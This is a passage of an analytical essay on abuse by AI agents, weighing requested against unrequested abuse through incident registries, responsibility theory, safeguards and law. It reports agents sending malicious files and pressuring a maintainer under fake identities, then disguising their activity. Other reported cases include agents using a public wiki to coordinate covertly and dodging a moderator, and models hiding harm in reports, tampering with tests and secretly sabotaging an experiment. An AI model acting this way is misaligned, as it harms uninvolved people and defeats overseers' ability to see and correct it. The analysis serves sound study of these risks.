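Confirmation is the defence most relevant to abuse, because it would have shown MJ Rathbun's operator the article before publication. But the simulated user never got tired and always knew what the task required, so the perfect score is an upper limit for human review. GPT-5.6-luna also finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234), although the other four models finished a larger share. Data-flow tracking would do little against abuse, since an agent can insult someone without moving any sensitive data.

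A simpler measure was to add a warning after each tool's output. On the replications where the models had failed most often, a warning naming the hazard and its consequence cut the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm to 1 in 40, and the other models' share to at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the share stayed between 83% and 98%. Repeating the user's rule also helped little, and the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs. Someone could try the same method on abuse by warning an agent, just before it posts, that the text will appear publicly under a real person's name, but these tests did not include that.

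### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, covering events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, such as incident databases, security advisories and court records, and merged duplicates. People made or settled every label, including one for the AI system's causal role.

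| Causal role | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 |
| A person acted on the system's output | 36 | 31 |
| Someone only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |

The role label prevents the common error of blaming an agent for something a person did with its output. It is sometimes hard to apply, and Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable. It also doesn't show what anyone intended, because an agent can act by accident or on a criminal's orders.

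A separate label marks 92 of the registry's 487 records as failures that no adversary triggered, and 87 of those did real harm. Some of the 487 records concern robots and self-driving vehicles. Among records of generative systems in which the agent acted, 81 involved real harm, and 34 of those (42%) were failures without an adversary. The corresponding figure in ROGUE-AI is 86%. The two catalogues cover different periods and use different definitions, but part of the gap is probably because ROGUE-AI excludes malicious owners, while the registry has a category for misuse. Because the percentages differ so much for similar events, neither can be applied to agents in general.

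Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail. The mix of sources depends on who publishes, and one independent research site supplied more records than any other source. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents. The registry excludes deepfakes, so it leaves out most of the directed sexual abuse that people produce with AI.

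### Two laboratory incidents that reached outsiders

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking exercises over 122 runs. According to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026), the agents went beyond the task in 10 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. One agent used a file-transfer service to send messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their coding tools to run malicious code. It also used invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, Scientific American reports.

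The maintainer refused the code. AISI writes in the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. AISI says its security team noticed the activity on 28 July because of unusual data transfers. Some exercises were set up incorrectly, which led agents to conclude that they had no legitimate way to finish. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. It calls the evidence so far "a mixed picture" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

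Most of this was attempted hacking and deception. A malicious file falls outside the definition of abusive content because it does not harass, threaten or degrade the person who receives it. The pressure on the maintainer comes closer to abuse. Using several invented people to urge one volunteer to change a decision could be harassment, depending on what was in the messages and whether they continued after a refusal. The published descriptions mention pressure but no threats or insults, so the case is borderline at most. If it counts, it was unrequested abuse, because the testers had set the agent an exercise but nobody had told it to approach these people.

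OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone could edit, as a private message board for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). According to Willison's timeline, they began posting lists of links there on 24 May 2026, and a moderator cleaned up on 2 June. They made some 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from one last burst in early July. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits in total.

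ROGUE-AI includes an experiment on how such message boards start. It was modelled on the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents also coordinated through a message board. The researchers ran 70 agents and gave half of them a task they could not finish without a missing key. When one line of the configuration mentioned a message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help. When the line mentioned a read-only copy of a website instead, none of the 70 posted. In a larger run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other agents.

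The agents wrote the wiki posts to one another and attacked no one, so the posts were not abusive content. They still made work for the moderator. Restoring pages as fast as a person can delete them would look like harassment if the aim were to wear that person down, but nothing suggests that it was. Both incidents show that agents under test can reach people who never agreed to take part, but neither is a clear case of abuse.

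### How incidents get into the record

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes at least three quantities. In its simplest form,

recorded incidents ≈ amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that reaches the record

ROGUE-AI's count of incidents without an attacker rose about sixfold between 2025 and 2026. If people also used agents about six times as much, and journalists and victims reported the same share of failures, each use was on average as safe as before.

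Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations (60%) and 4 million of the 2025 conversations (33%). Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12, even though the share of bad responses fell. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, but even a large error would not close the gap between 12 entries and millions of conversations.

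Incident records that rely on news reports can undercount both kinds of abuse. Unrequested insults and sexual advances usually happen in private, and most users never tell a journalist, but a chatbot that tells a student to die is surprising enough to make the news. Fake nudes have become so common that Mengesha and colleagues recommend measuring them with surveys instead of incident reports. These biases could make the recorded ratio of directed to unrequested abuse too high or too low.

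Counting by incident distorts the ratio further. Allmendinger and colleagues count a harmful event or an ongoing episode as one incident, so the millions of sexualised images that Grok posted could count the same as Gemini's single message. If they counted images or victims instead, human-directed abuse would far exceed the abuse that AI systems produce on their own.

Companies seldom report their own incidents. The company involved mentioned the incident in its securities filings in less than 2% of Allmendinger and colleagues' 1,901 cases. Outside researchers discovered the AI agents' activity on a German wiki in late August. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security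 incident, which it disclosed the next day, and the wiki activity as misalignment. How a company classifies an event can therefore determine whether the public hears about it. A few days later, Fortune reported, again based on outsiders' findings, that the agents' activity was more widespread than previously believed.

Reports can also be wrong about who caused an incident. Wang, Alam and colleagues checked a headline that said an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error. The researchers corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model.

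### Labels from language models

Language models now write or label much of the record, and the wiki incident shows the errors this can cause. The OECD's monitor has at least three machine-written entries for it. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says the incident began in May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) says it began in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges it with the attack on Hugging Face. A tally of entries by date would count the incident more than once and place it in years when it did not happen. Allmendinger and colleagues removed duplicates before counting, but they used language models for that step too.

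Models do better at applying labels from written rules. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, and its labels agreed very closely with a person's on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. ROGUE-AI used two models from different companies and a third to settle disagreements. The third model also relabelled the 72 cases of real harm without seeing the earlier labels, and in 66 of them its label for whether an attacker was present matched the earlier one. Even if the original labels were wrong in all six disputed cases, the number of cases without an attacker would still be between 56 and 68, so that many labelling errors wouldn't change the main result.

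High agreement shows that two readers understood a report in the same way, but the report may still be wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues told their models to use only the database record and the articles it cites. If those articles report that an agent attacked someone on its own, the models will label the attack that way, even if the operator secretly ordered it. The agent's own account can't be relied on to correct this. In ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

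### Why the records contain so little abuse

Most agent records concern damage to data and systems. Among ROGUE-AI's 72 cases of real harm, 32 involved lost data, 10 involved leaked data and 10 involved agents that escaped their contained environment. None of its nine root causes describes hostility towards a person. An attack like MJ Rathbun's would probably fall under "goal overreach" or "unchecked authority", together with cases where agents tampered with tests or published private screenshots, so readers couldn't identify it from the totals. Kumar and colleagues mention "uncommanded publication" among the failures that involve no adversary, but they don't say how often the published text attacked anyone.

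The lack of abuse in these catalogues is weak evidence that agents rarely commit it. The compilers searched mainly for security failures. Abuse is also harder to identify, because a company that loses its database has an engineer who can explain what happened, while someone who receives a cruel message may not know that an agent sent it. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents.

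Even a collection of such cases might not show whether a person asked for the abuse, because public reports seldom include the records an investigator would need. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that few reports include even the model and version or the system prompt.

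## The arguments for and against a separate category

Whether directed and unrequested abuse belong in separate categories depends on what the categories are for, so even complete records of who asked for what would not settle the question. A court wants to know whom to blame, a developer wants to know what to fix, and the target may only want the content removed. The main arguments concern intention, blame, prevention and the target's injury, and they support different conclusions.

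### Whether abuse needs someone who means it

The argument from intention is an argument against a separate category.

1. Content is abuse only if someone means to harm the target or disregards a risk of harming them.
2. An AI system means nothing and disregards nothing.
3. So when an AI system produces hostile content, either a person was at fault or nobody was.
4. If a person was at fault, the abuse is a human wrong. If nobody was, it is an accident.
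5. Human wrongs and accidents are familiar categories, so there is no need for another.

In *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, the blogger chorrocks argues that because an AI system has no wants, responsibility for what it produces falls entirely on the people who designed, deployed or used it. The essay cites an audit by Harvard Business School researchers of 1,200 conversations in which users of six companion apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the app pressed the user to stay, for instance by making them feel guilty. Only one of the six apps never did this, which suggests that the other companies could have avoided it.

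No user had asked for the guilt, but chorrocks would still call it human wrongdoing and grade it by what the company knew. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and reckless if it knows of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway. It commits intentional misconduct if it uses tactics it knows to be harmful. By these definitions, Replika's maker was reckless if it read users' early complaints of sexual harassment and carried on.

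The weakest premise is that abuse requires intention or disregard. A man who keeps sending sexual jokes to a colleague is harassing her even if he sincerely thinks she enjoys them. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, unwanted conduct related to characteristics such as sex or race can be harassment because of its effect on someone's dignity, whatever its purpose, if it is reasonable for it to have that effect. But the Act still requires a person who engages in the conduct, so it supports only part of the objection.

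Safety engineers measure risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, whether or not a person is responsible for it. They have traditionally counted only physical harm. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding psychological harm and names toxic content from generative AI as one source. An engineer who followed this proposal would record the Gemini message as a safety failure regardless of anyone's intent.

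Defining abuse by its effect alone would make the category too broad, since an honest bad review can hurt as much as an insult. A text is abusive largely because of its meaning in context, and a reader can often recognise a threat without knowing who or what wrote it. A text can therefore be abusive even if nobody deserves blame for it, although intention matters for deciding whether anyone does.

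The premise that AI systems intend nothing is also open to question. Functional accounts of agency attribute goals to a system based on its behaviour, whether or not it experiences anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think it is reasonable to say that even current AI systems have goals. If MJ Rathbun acted alone, its behaviour fits such an account, since it researched its target and posted a second link when the first one failed.

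Having goals in this sense does not make a system blameworthy. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if other people's reactions can affect them. Today's AI systems do not meet this condition, so the chapter calls it absurd to hold them responsible. Even the capacity to suffer would not be enough, since nobody holds a dog responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

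If both points are right, "a human wrong or an accident" does not cover every case. A system can pursue a harmful course even when no person is at fault and the system cannot be at fault. This differs from an ordinary accident because the system may work around attempts to stop it. For example, OpenAI's agents made backup copies of wiki pages when they noticed a moderator deleting them.

### What "rogue" and "autonomous" leave out

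Some critics think the words people use for these cases attribute too much agency to AI systems. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures the real issues. Medsker and Virmani make a similar complaint about "autonomous" in *The accountability vacuum* (2026). Engineers use the word for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can give itself moral laws and act on them, which no current AI system can do.

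Medsker and Virmani worry that when a company attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous behaviour", the explanation sounds complete and nobody asks who chose the training, the permissions and the setting. They want incident reports to name those decisions. In the MJ Rathbun case, such a report would record that the operator gave the agent a public blog, told it to answer comments without asking, and left it running under instructions not to stand down. All of this could be true even if the agent chose its own victim, and it shows what the operator could have done differently.

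An experiment suggests that the description of an AI system affects how people assign blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. When the story presented a single AI system, participants put the user's blame at 50 out of 100 on average. The average was 28 in another group, whose story divided the system into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user did the same thing in both versions, and participants were not told to divide a fixed amount of blame.

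Blaming a person can also hide decisions. After its coding agent deleted a live system in 2025, Amazon called the outage "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that the engineer had no way to interrupt the deletion. They use researcher M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. An operator could likewise be blamed when the fault lay with a model that became abusive under reasonable instructions.

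Such language is hard to avoid altogether. Moody's own article describes agents "taking over" a wiki and impersonating its administrator using an account name with one Cyrillic letter. Those verbs help readers understand what happened, and replacing them with "the software generated account-creation requests" would hide the deception. The label "unrequested" carries less of this risk than "rogue" because it means that nobody asked for the content and leaves open who made it likely.

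### Whether anyone is fully to blame

The argument from responsibility supports a separate category.

1. A person is fully to blame for a harm only if they could foresee it and control what caused it.
2. Someone who orders abusive content usually meets this condition.
3. For some unrequested abuse, nobody meets it.
4. So nobody is fully to blame for that abuse.
5. A harm for which nobody is fully to blame needs different treatment from one with an obvious culprit, and therefore a category of its own.

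Andreas Matthias named the underlying problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people normally hold whoever controls a machine responsible for it. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings. Such systems learn by trial and error, so they make mistakes even when working normally. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he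 thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

Today's language models only partly fit this description. A developer usually stops training a model before releasing it and can test the version it sells. But an agent that edits its own persona file changes while in use, and it may act for days before its operator checks on it.

#### Blame without control

Requiring control at the moment of harm is too strict a test of responsibility. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but knew of the risk and chose to drive. To be responsible, the driver only needed to foresee that driving could lead to this kind of accident, not this particular one. Developers and operators are in a similar position if they know that their systems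 sometimes abuse people, even though they cannot predict whom.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle makes a mistake and injures bystanders. She could not predict its behaviour, but that does not excuse her, because she should have taken more care. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only if the harm results from neither carelessness nor malice, and he asks those who believe in such gaps to specify when that happens.

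Like this engineer, MJ Rathbun's operator arranged no check on what the agent published. People disagree about whether the operator could have foreseen an attack. Shambaugh writes that if the operator wrote the combative persona file, the attack was a "predictable (even if unintended) consequence". He also quotes a writer called Theahura, who describes the same file as "a very tame configuration". They may both be right, because the danger came from combining a fairly mild file with unsupervised publishing, and an operator can be careless about that combination without writing anything alarming.

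But a careless operator would be to blame for running an agent without supervision, whereas one who ordered the attack would be to blame for the attack itself. Königs deliberately considers only cases in which nobody is responsible, and leaves aside those in which responsibility is merely reduced. His reply therefore shows that somebody is often to blame for unrequested abuse, but not that they are as much to blame as a person who orders it.

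#### Cases that remain

The Cambridge chapter accepts that a gap may exist if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Threats from a chatbot fine-tuned on flawed code would have been an example in 2024, but not since researchers published the effect. Blame is therefore a poor basis for a lasting classification, because a category defined by its absence would lose cases as knowledge improved, even if the content and its causes stayed the same.

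In other supposed gaps, someone is responsible but the target can't find them. The chapter compares this to stepping in chewing gum that a stranger dropped before walking away. An anonymous operator is in the stranger's position. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes treating such "epistemic" gaps separately from misplaced control. The two need different remedies, since tracing an agent to its owner would close the epistemic gap but do nothing about a harm the owner could not have foreseen.

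Too many people may also share responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may act on a mixture of the system prompt, the user's request, its own earlier text and material from other agents. The Cambridge chapter illustrates the same difficulty with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning light. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to say how much each had contributed.

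Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), generalizes from cases like this and argues that there is a "responsibility abundance" rather than a gap. By responsibility he means owing the victim an answer. People owe one if they helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck should still explain to the parents what happened, and would wrong them by walking away. On this view, MJ Rathbun's operator owes Shambaugh an answer, and the company behind the model may owe him one too.

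Kiener separates owing an explanation from being to blame, so he can accept that nobody is fully to blame for some unrequested abuse. But his view weakens the argument that such abuse therefore needs a separate category. If someone always owes the target an explanation, the two kinds of abuse differ more in what the responsible people must explain than in whether anyone is responsible. In practice, though, when several people owe an explanation, each can point to the others.

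### Which safeguards work for which kind

The argument from prevention also favours a separate category, and it depends less on theories of blame.

1. Refusals, bans on users and the threat of punishment prevent abuse only if a person wants it.
2. Testing a system's character, limiting what it can publish and requiring approval before it posts can prevent abuse that nobody wants.
3. Harms that need different safeguards belong in separate categories.
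4. So directed and unrequested abuse belong in separate categories.

The argument for a separate category is close to Google DeepMind's reason for sorting risks by intent. It is right that refusals and bans don't address abuse that comes from the model itself. In the Gemini case, a student had asked about the care of older people, so the model had no harmful request to refuse, and banning the student would have punished the victim of the model's message.

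Punishment can deter only someone who can change their behaviour, but that person need not be malicious. A fine for leaving an agent unsupervised would give careless operators a reason to take care, even though none of them meant to hurt anyone. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly suggests that evidence of negligent policies could shift the balance of blame after an incident.

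Several other safeguards also work for both kinds of abuse.

| Safeguard | Against directed abuse | Against unrequested abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing abusive requests | Works unless the user disguises the request | Does nothing, because there is no request |
| Banning users | Stops repeat offenders until they open new accounts | Does nothing, and may remove the victim |
| Penalties | Can deter people who want to cause harm | Can make operators and developers more careful |
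| Filtering outputs | Works when the content is recognisably abusive | Works under the same condition |
| Testing the model and persona file before release | Shows how readily the system complies with abusive requests | Can reveal hostile tendencies, but will miss very rare ones |
| Operator's approval before posting | Fails if the operator wants the attack | Works if the operator reads the draft carefully |
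| Limits on how many messages an agent can send, and to whom | Reduces the scale of a campaign | Reduces the scale of a campaign |
| Logs and traceable ownership | Helps to identify the person who gave the order | Helps to find the cause and warn the owner |

The distinction between abuse by AI systems themselves and human misuse is clearest for refusals, user bans and operator approval. An output filter can block a threat regardless of why the model wrote it, and a cap on messages also works regardless of the cause. A developer who built only these shared safeguards would cover much of both kinds of abuse.

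Approval by a simulated user did well in ROGUE-AI's tests, but Medsker and Virmani set three conditions for genuine approval by a person. The reviewer needs to know why the agent proposes the action and whether anyone can reverse it, needs enough time to decide, and needs a veto that the software enforces. An instruction in a persona file fails the last condition, because the agent can ignore or rewrite the file. Two readers of Shambaugh's post made the same point while promoting their own agent software. One wrote that an enforced approval step would have kept the attack in a queue as a "pending draft".

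Shared safeguards are a good reply to the argument as stated, but measures against one kind of abuse can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define an aligned system, roughly, as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. Such a system is also useful to people with malicious aims, so they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. Their paper is about catastrophes caused by future systems far more capable than people, and they say only that the same trade-off "might exist" for current AI, with less severe consequences.

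A model trained to follow users' wishes very closely would be less likely to insult anyone on its own initiative, but more likely to write an insult that a user requests. A model trained to act on its own principles might refuse the request, but it might also turn against people whose behaviour it judges to be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment it objected to, which shows that this risk is real, although that case involved no abuse.

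A developer who counted only the total number of abusive outputs could miss a change in their causes. If directed abuse rose by 500 cases and unrequested abuse fell by 500, the total would stay the same, but the causes and many of the victims would be different. This is the best reason for keeping two categories, even if most safeguards serve both. It supports measuring the two kinds separately, but leaves open whether either is morally worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a trade-off between the two isn't inevitable, and they recommend measures such as better governance and external controls on AI systems.

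### Whether the target's injury is the same

The argument from the target's position goes against a separate category.

1. A classification of abuse should follow the injury to the target.
2. The injury is the same whoever or whatever produced the content.
3. So directed and unrequested abuse belong in one category.

The argument is sound for injuries that depend on what other people see and believe, such as damage to a reputation.

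Other injuries depend partly on what the target believes about the source, and those beliefs may be wrong. Many of the women in the Minnesota case knew the man who made the images, so they also had to cope with betrayal by someone they had trusted. An unprovoked message from a chatbot involves no betrayal of that kind, but it may still frighten its reader badly, and someone who regarded the chatbot as a friend could feel betrayed too.

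The risk of further abuse also differs, because a person with a grudge may try again. One reader of Shambaugh's post described deleting a social media page after about 300 bots flooded it with insults and personal information, and attributed the bots to a stalker. If no person is behind the abuse, shutting down the agent or deleting the hostile note from its memory may stop it. But the same model may go on to abuse other people, so for the public as a whole, unrequested abuse is not always easier to stop.

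An apology also means something different when an AI system produced the abuse. Kiener thinks that anyone answering a victim should acknowledge their part in the harm and give an assurance that they respect other people's rights. MJ Rathbun could write the words, but it could not give much of an assurance, because its later behaviour depended on its instructions, its memory and whichever model the operator chose next. The operator could have given one, but apologised only conditionally. Another paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, considers whether certain people could take responsibility for harm by an AI system simply by saying that they do. If so, an operator who was not at fault could still give the target a meaningful apology.

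Redress raises a similar question. The Cambridge chapter explains punishment partly as a way of affirming that the victim has dignity and that the wrong denied it. When there is no one to punish, a community can affirm this in other ways, and the chapter gives the example of a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon. For someone who has been abused, the nearest equivalents might be a public correction and prompt removal of the content. Königs goes further and doubts that responsibility gaps would be much of a problem even if they existed. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that an unfilled responsibility gap has to matter to someone, just as a calamity has to bother someone. This reply is more persuasive for abuse than for a broken lift, because people who have been humiliated often want someone to admit that it was wrong.

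An experiment could test how much these differences matter to targets. It could show people the same hostile message about themselves, tell half of them that a person had ordered it, and compare their distress and what they wanted done. Until someone does this, it seems too strong to claim either that the injury is always the same or that the two kinds of injury have little in common. A service that supports victims has good reason to accept both kinds of case in one category and then ask whether a person may be behind the abuse.

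### A scale from directed to unrequested

If abuse can be partly directed, a scale might describe it better than two categories. At one end, a person chooses the victim and dictates the words. A little further along, the person names the victim but leaves the wording to the system. Requests for hostility towards nobody in particular come next, followed by instructions that only make hostility more likely. At the other end, nobody has requested or encouraged hostility. Shambaugh describes a small part of this scale, a "spectrum" between an operator who wrote a combative persona file and an agent that edited its own file until it was combative.

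Carro and Lagnado tested three points on a similar scale, again using the hacking story. About 160 people rated how much they blamed the user and the AI system, from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the system to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
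| The system chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Blame shifted sharply when the user no longer ordered the hacking, then hardly changed when the system also chose its own aim. This looks more like two categories than a smooth scale, divided as in the working labels by whether the user requested the harm. Participants still gave the careless user a good deal of blame for hacking the user hadn't requested.

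The experiment can't settle the question, however. It concerned theft, and it measured how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should. A combative persona file falls somewhere between an explicit order and a harmless request, and the experiment included no such case. In a further version, an AI system told a person to make money and the person chose to hack. Participants gave the person a blame rating of 94 and the system 25, so they judged the same conduct differently depending on whether a human or a machine did it.

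#### The persona file as a test

A scale should be able to place a file that makes abuse likely but contains no order to commit it. MJ Rathbun's file mixed combative lines with calls for restraint, and its position depends on what the scale measures.

If abuse is classified by how much of it a person specified, the file falls near the unrequested end, because it named no victim and ordered no attack. But this measure is easy to exploit. An operator who wanted a particular maintainer attacked could write a file telling the agent never to forgive a rejection, then send the agent to that maintainer's project and wait. The operator would have intended the attack without ordering it, and could make the file look even more innocent by adding a line about kindness.

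A second possible measure is how much the file raised the chance of an attack. Let p₁ be the chance of an attack with the file and p₀ the chance with a neutral one. The share of attacks that would not have happened under the neutral file is then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose an agent attacks a maintainer after one in 20 rejections with the file and one in 1,000 without it. By this measure, the file accounts for (0.05 − 0.001) / 0.05, or 98%, of the attacks, which puts the case close to the directed end. If the file's wording were the same but the rate without it were one in 25, the file would account for only 20% of the attacks, and the model itself would deserve most of the attention.

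The third measure is what the operator knew or wanted. Someone who copied a combative file for fun, someone who had seen the agent insult people before, and someone who hoped for a public fight could all use the same words. These three cases correspond roughly to chorrocks's negligence, recklessness and intentional misconduct, although the first might not even be negligent if nothing suggested a risk. If the agent had added the combative lines itself, the operator might have known nothing about them, but the lines would have affected the chance of an attack just as much.

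A single scale hides important differences, because the same file can be near one end by its wording and near the other by its effect. Averaging the two would not help an investigator. Investigators would do better to record separately what the person specified, how far their instructions raised the chance of abuse, and what they knew. Asking whether anyone requested the content is still a useful first step, because this is often the easiest question to answer and the answer shows a developer whether a refusal could have helped.

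## Who is liable in law

Courts generally ask whether a particular person or company did what a law forbids, with the state of mind that law requires. Whether someone requested the abusive content matters mainly as evidence of that state of mind. Prosecutors can therefore use ordinary criminal law against someone who requests and spreads such content. If nobody requested it, the target usually has to sue a company or an operator that never wanted it produced.

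### What prosecutors must prove

Nobody escapes a charge because software made the content. But offences differ in what the defendant must have intended or known.

| Offence | State of mind that the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|
| Cyberstalking (US federal law) | An intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to put someone under surveillance for such a purpose |
| Threats of violence (US) | At least conscious disregard of a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat |
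| Publishing an AI-made intimate image of an adult (US Take It Down Act, 2025) | Knowing publication without consent, which either was meant to cause harm or did cause it |
| Making an intimate image of an adult, or asking someone for one (England and Wales) | An intention to make or request it, without a reasonable belief that the person consents |
| Harassment (England and Wales) | A course of conduct that the defendant knew, or ought to have known, was harassment |

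The Ohio man who sent women fake nudes of themselves pleaded guilty to cyberstalking. Sending a pornographic video of a woman to her co-workers is strong evidence of an intent to harass her. Intent is harder to prove against a man who makes such images and keeps them to himself. The Take It Down Act would not cover him, because it punishes publishing or threatening to publish. In England, making the images would be an offence whether or not he wanted to hurt anyone.

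None of these offences can apply to an AI system, since a defendant has to be a person or an organisation. If an agent attacks a stranger on its own, its operator lacks the intent that cyberstalking requires. The English harassment offence could still apply, because it covers an operator who "ought to have known" what the agent was doing. That offence requires a course of conduct, which could include forty messages sent after a refusal but not a single article. A court would still have to decide whether the agent's messages counted as the operator's conduct.

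### When the provider is liable as well

A provider can be liable for directed abuse even if it did not intend the abuse. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, is suing xAI in New York over fake sexual images of her. Her claims include defective design and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). The plaintiffs in a class action filed in California the same month allege that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and left out safeguards, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs. If the claimants win, xAI would have to pay damages for its own design choices, and the users who typed the requests could still be prosecuted.

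The California litigation has also involved an argument about whether later terms of service bind people who opened accounts years ago, KQED reports. Questions like this can delay a ruling on the design itself.

Aiding and abetting someone else's wrongdoing requires more than supplying a tool that others misuse. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use the same service as everyone else. A chatbot open to the public resembles Twitter in this respect, but it generates content itself, whereas Twitter did not write the group's posts.

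Other duties begin when a provider receives a complaint. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The deadline is the same whether a person ordered the image or an AI agent posted it without being asked.

### Who publishes a chatbot's statement

Targets have most directly challenged chatbots' own words by suing for defamation. In the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault. A private individual normally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

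Defamation law doesn't cover a good deal of abuse. The Gemini message insulted Vidhay Reddy directly but made no factual claim that could damage his reputation. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered his sons, but this was in response to his own question. He would have to show that someone else received the claim too.

In defamation law, telling one person other than the statement's subject is enough for publication, so a chatbot's reply to a single user can count. Who has published that reply is less clear. OpenAI argued in the Georgia case *Walters v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT's output was not publication. The judge refused to dismiss the case at that stage but gave no reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) calls the question one of the most difficult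 in this area for English courts, which have dealt with search engines and social networks but not with a company whose own system composes the statement.

The company that runs the AI system is the most natural party to hold liable, because it trained or chose the model and its servers produced and delivered the words. A user who asked an innocent question had no part in any accusation in the reply, but a user who repeats the accusation becomes a publisher too. A Hamburg court took this view of the company's liability in 2025, when it ordered xAI to stop Grok's public account on X from repeating a false claim about how a campaign group was funded.

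After deciding who published the statement, a court must still decide whose state of mind counts. At a newspaper, a reporter and an editor read a sentence before it is published, but nobody at an AI company reads the system's output before it appears. Fault has to lie elsewhere, such as in the system's design or the handling of complaints.

### Why Mark Walters lost

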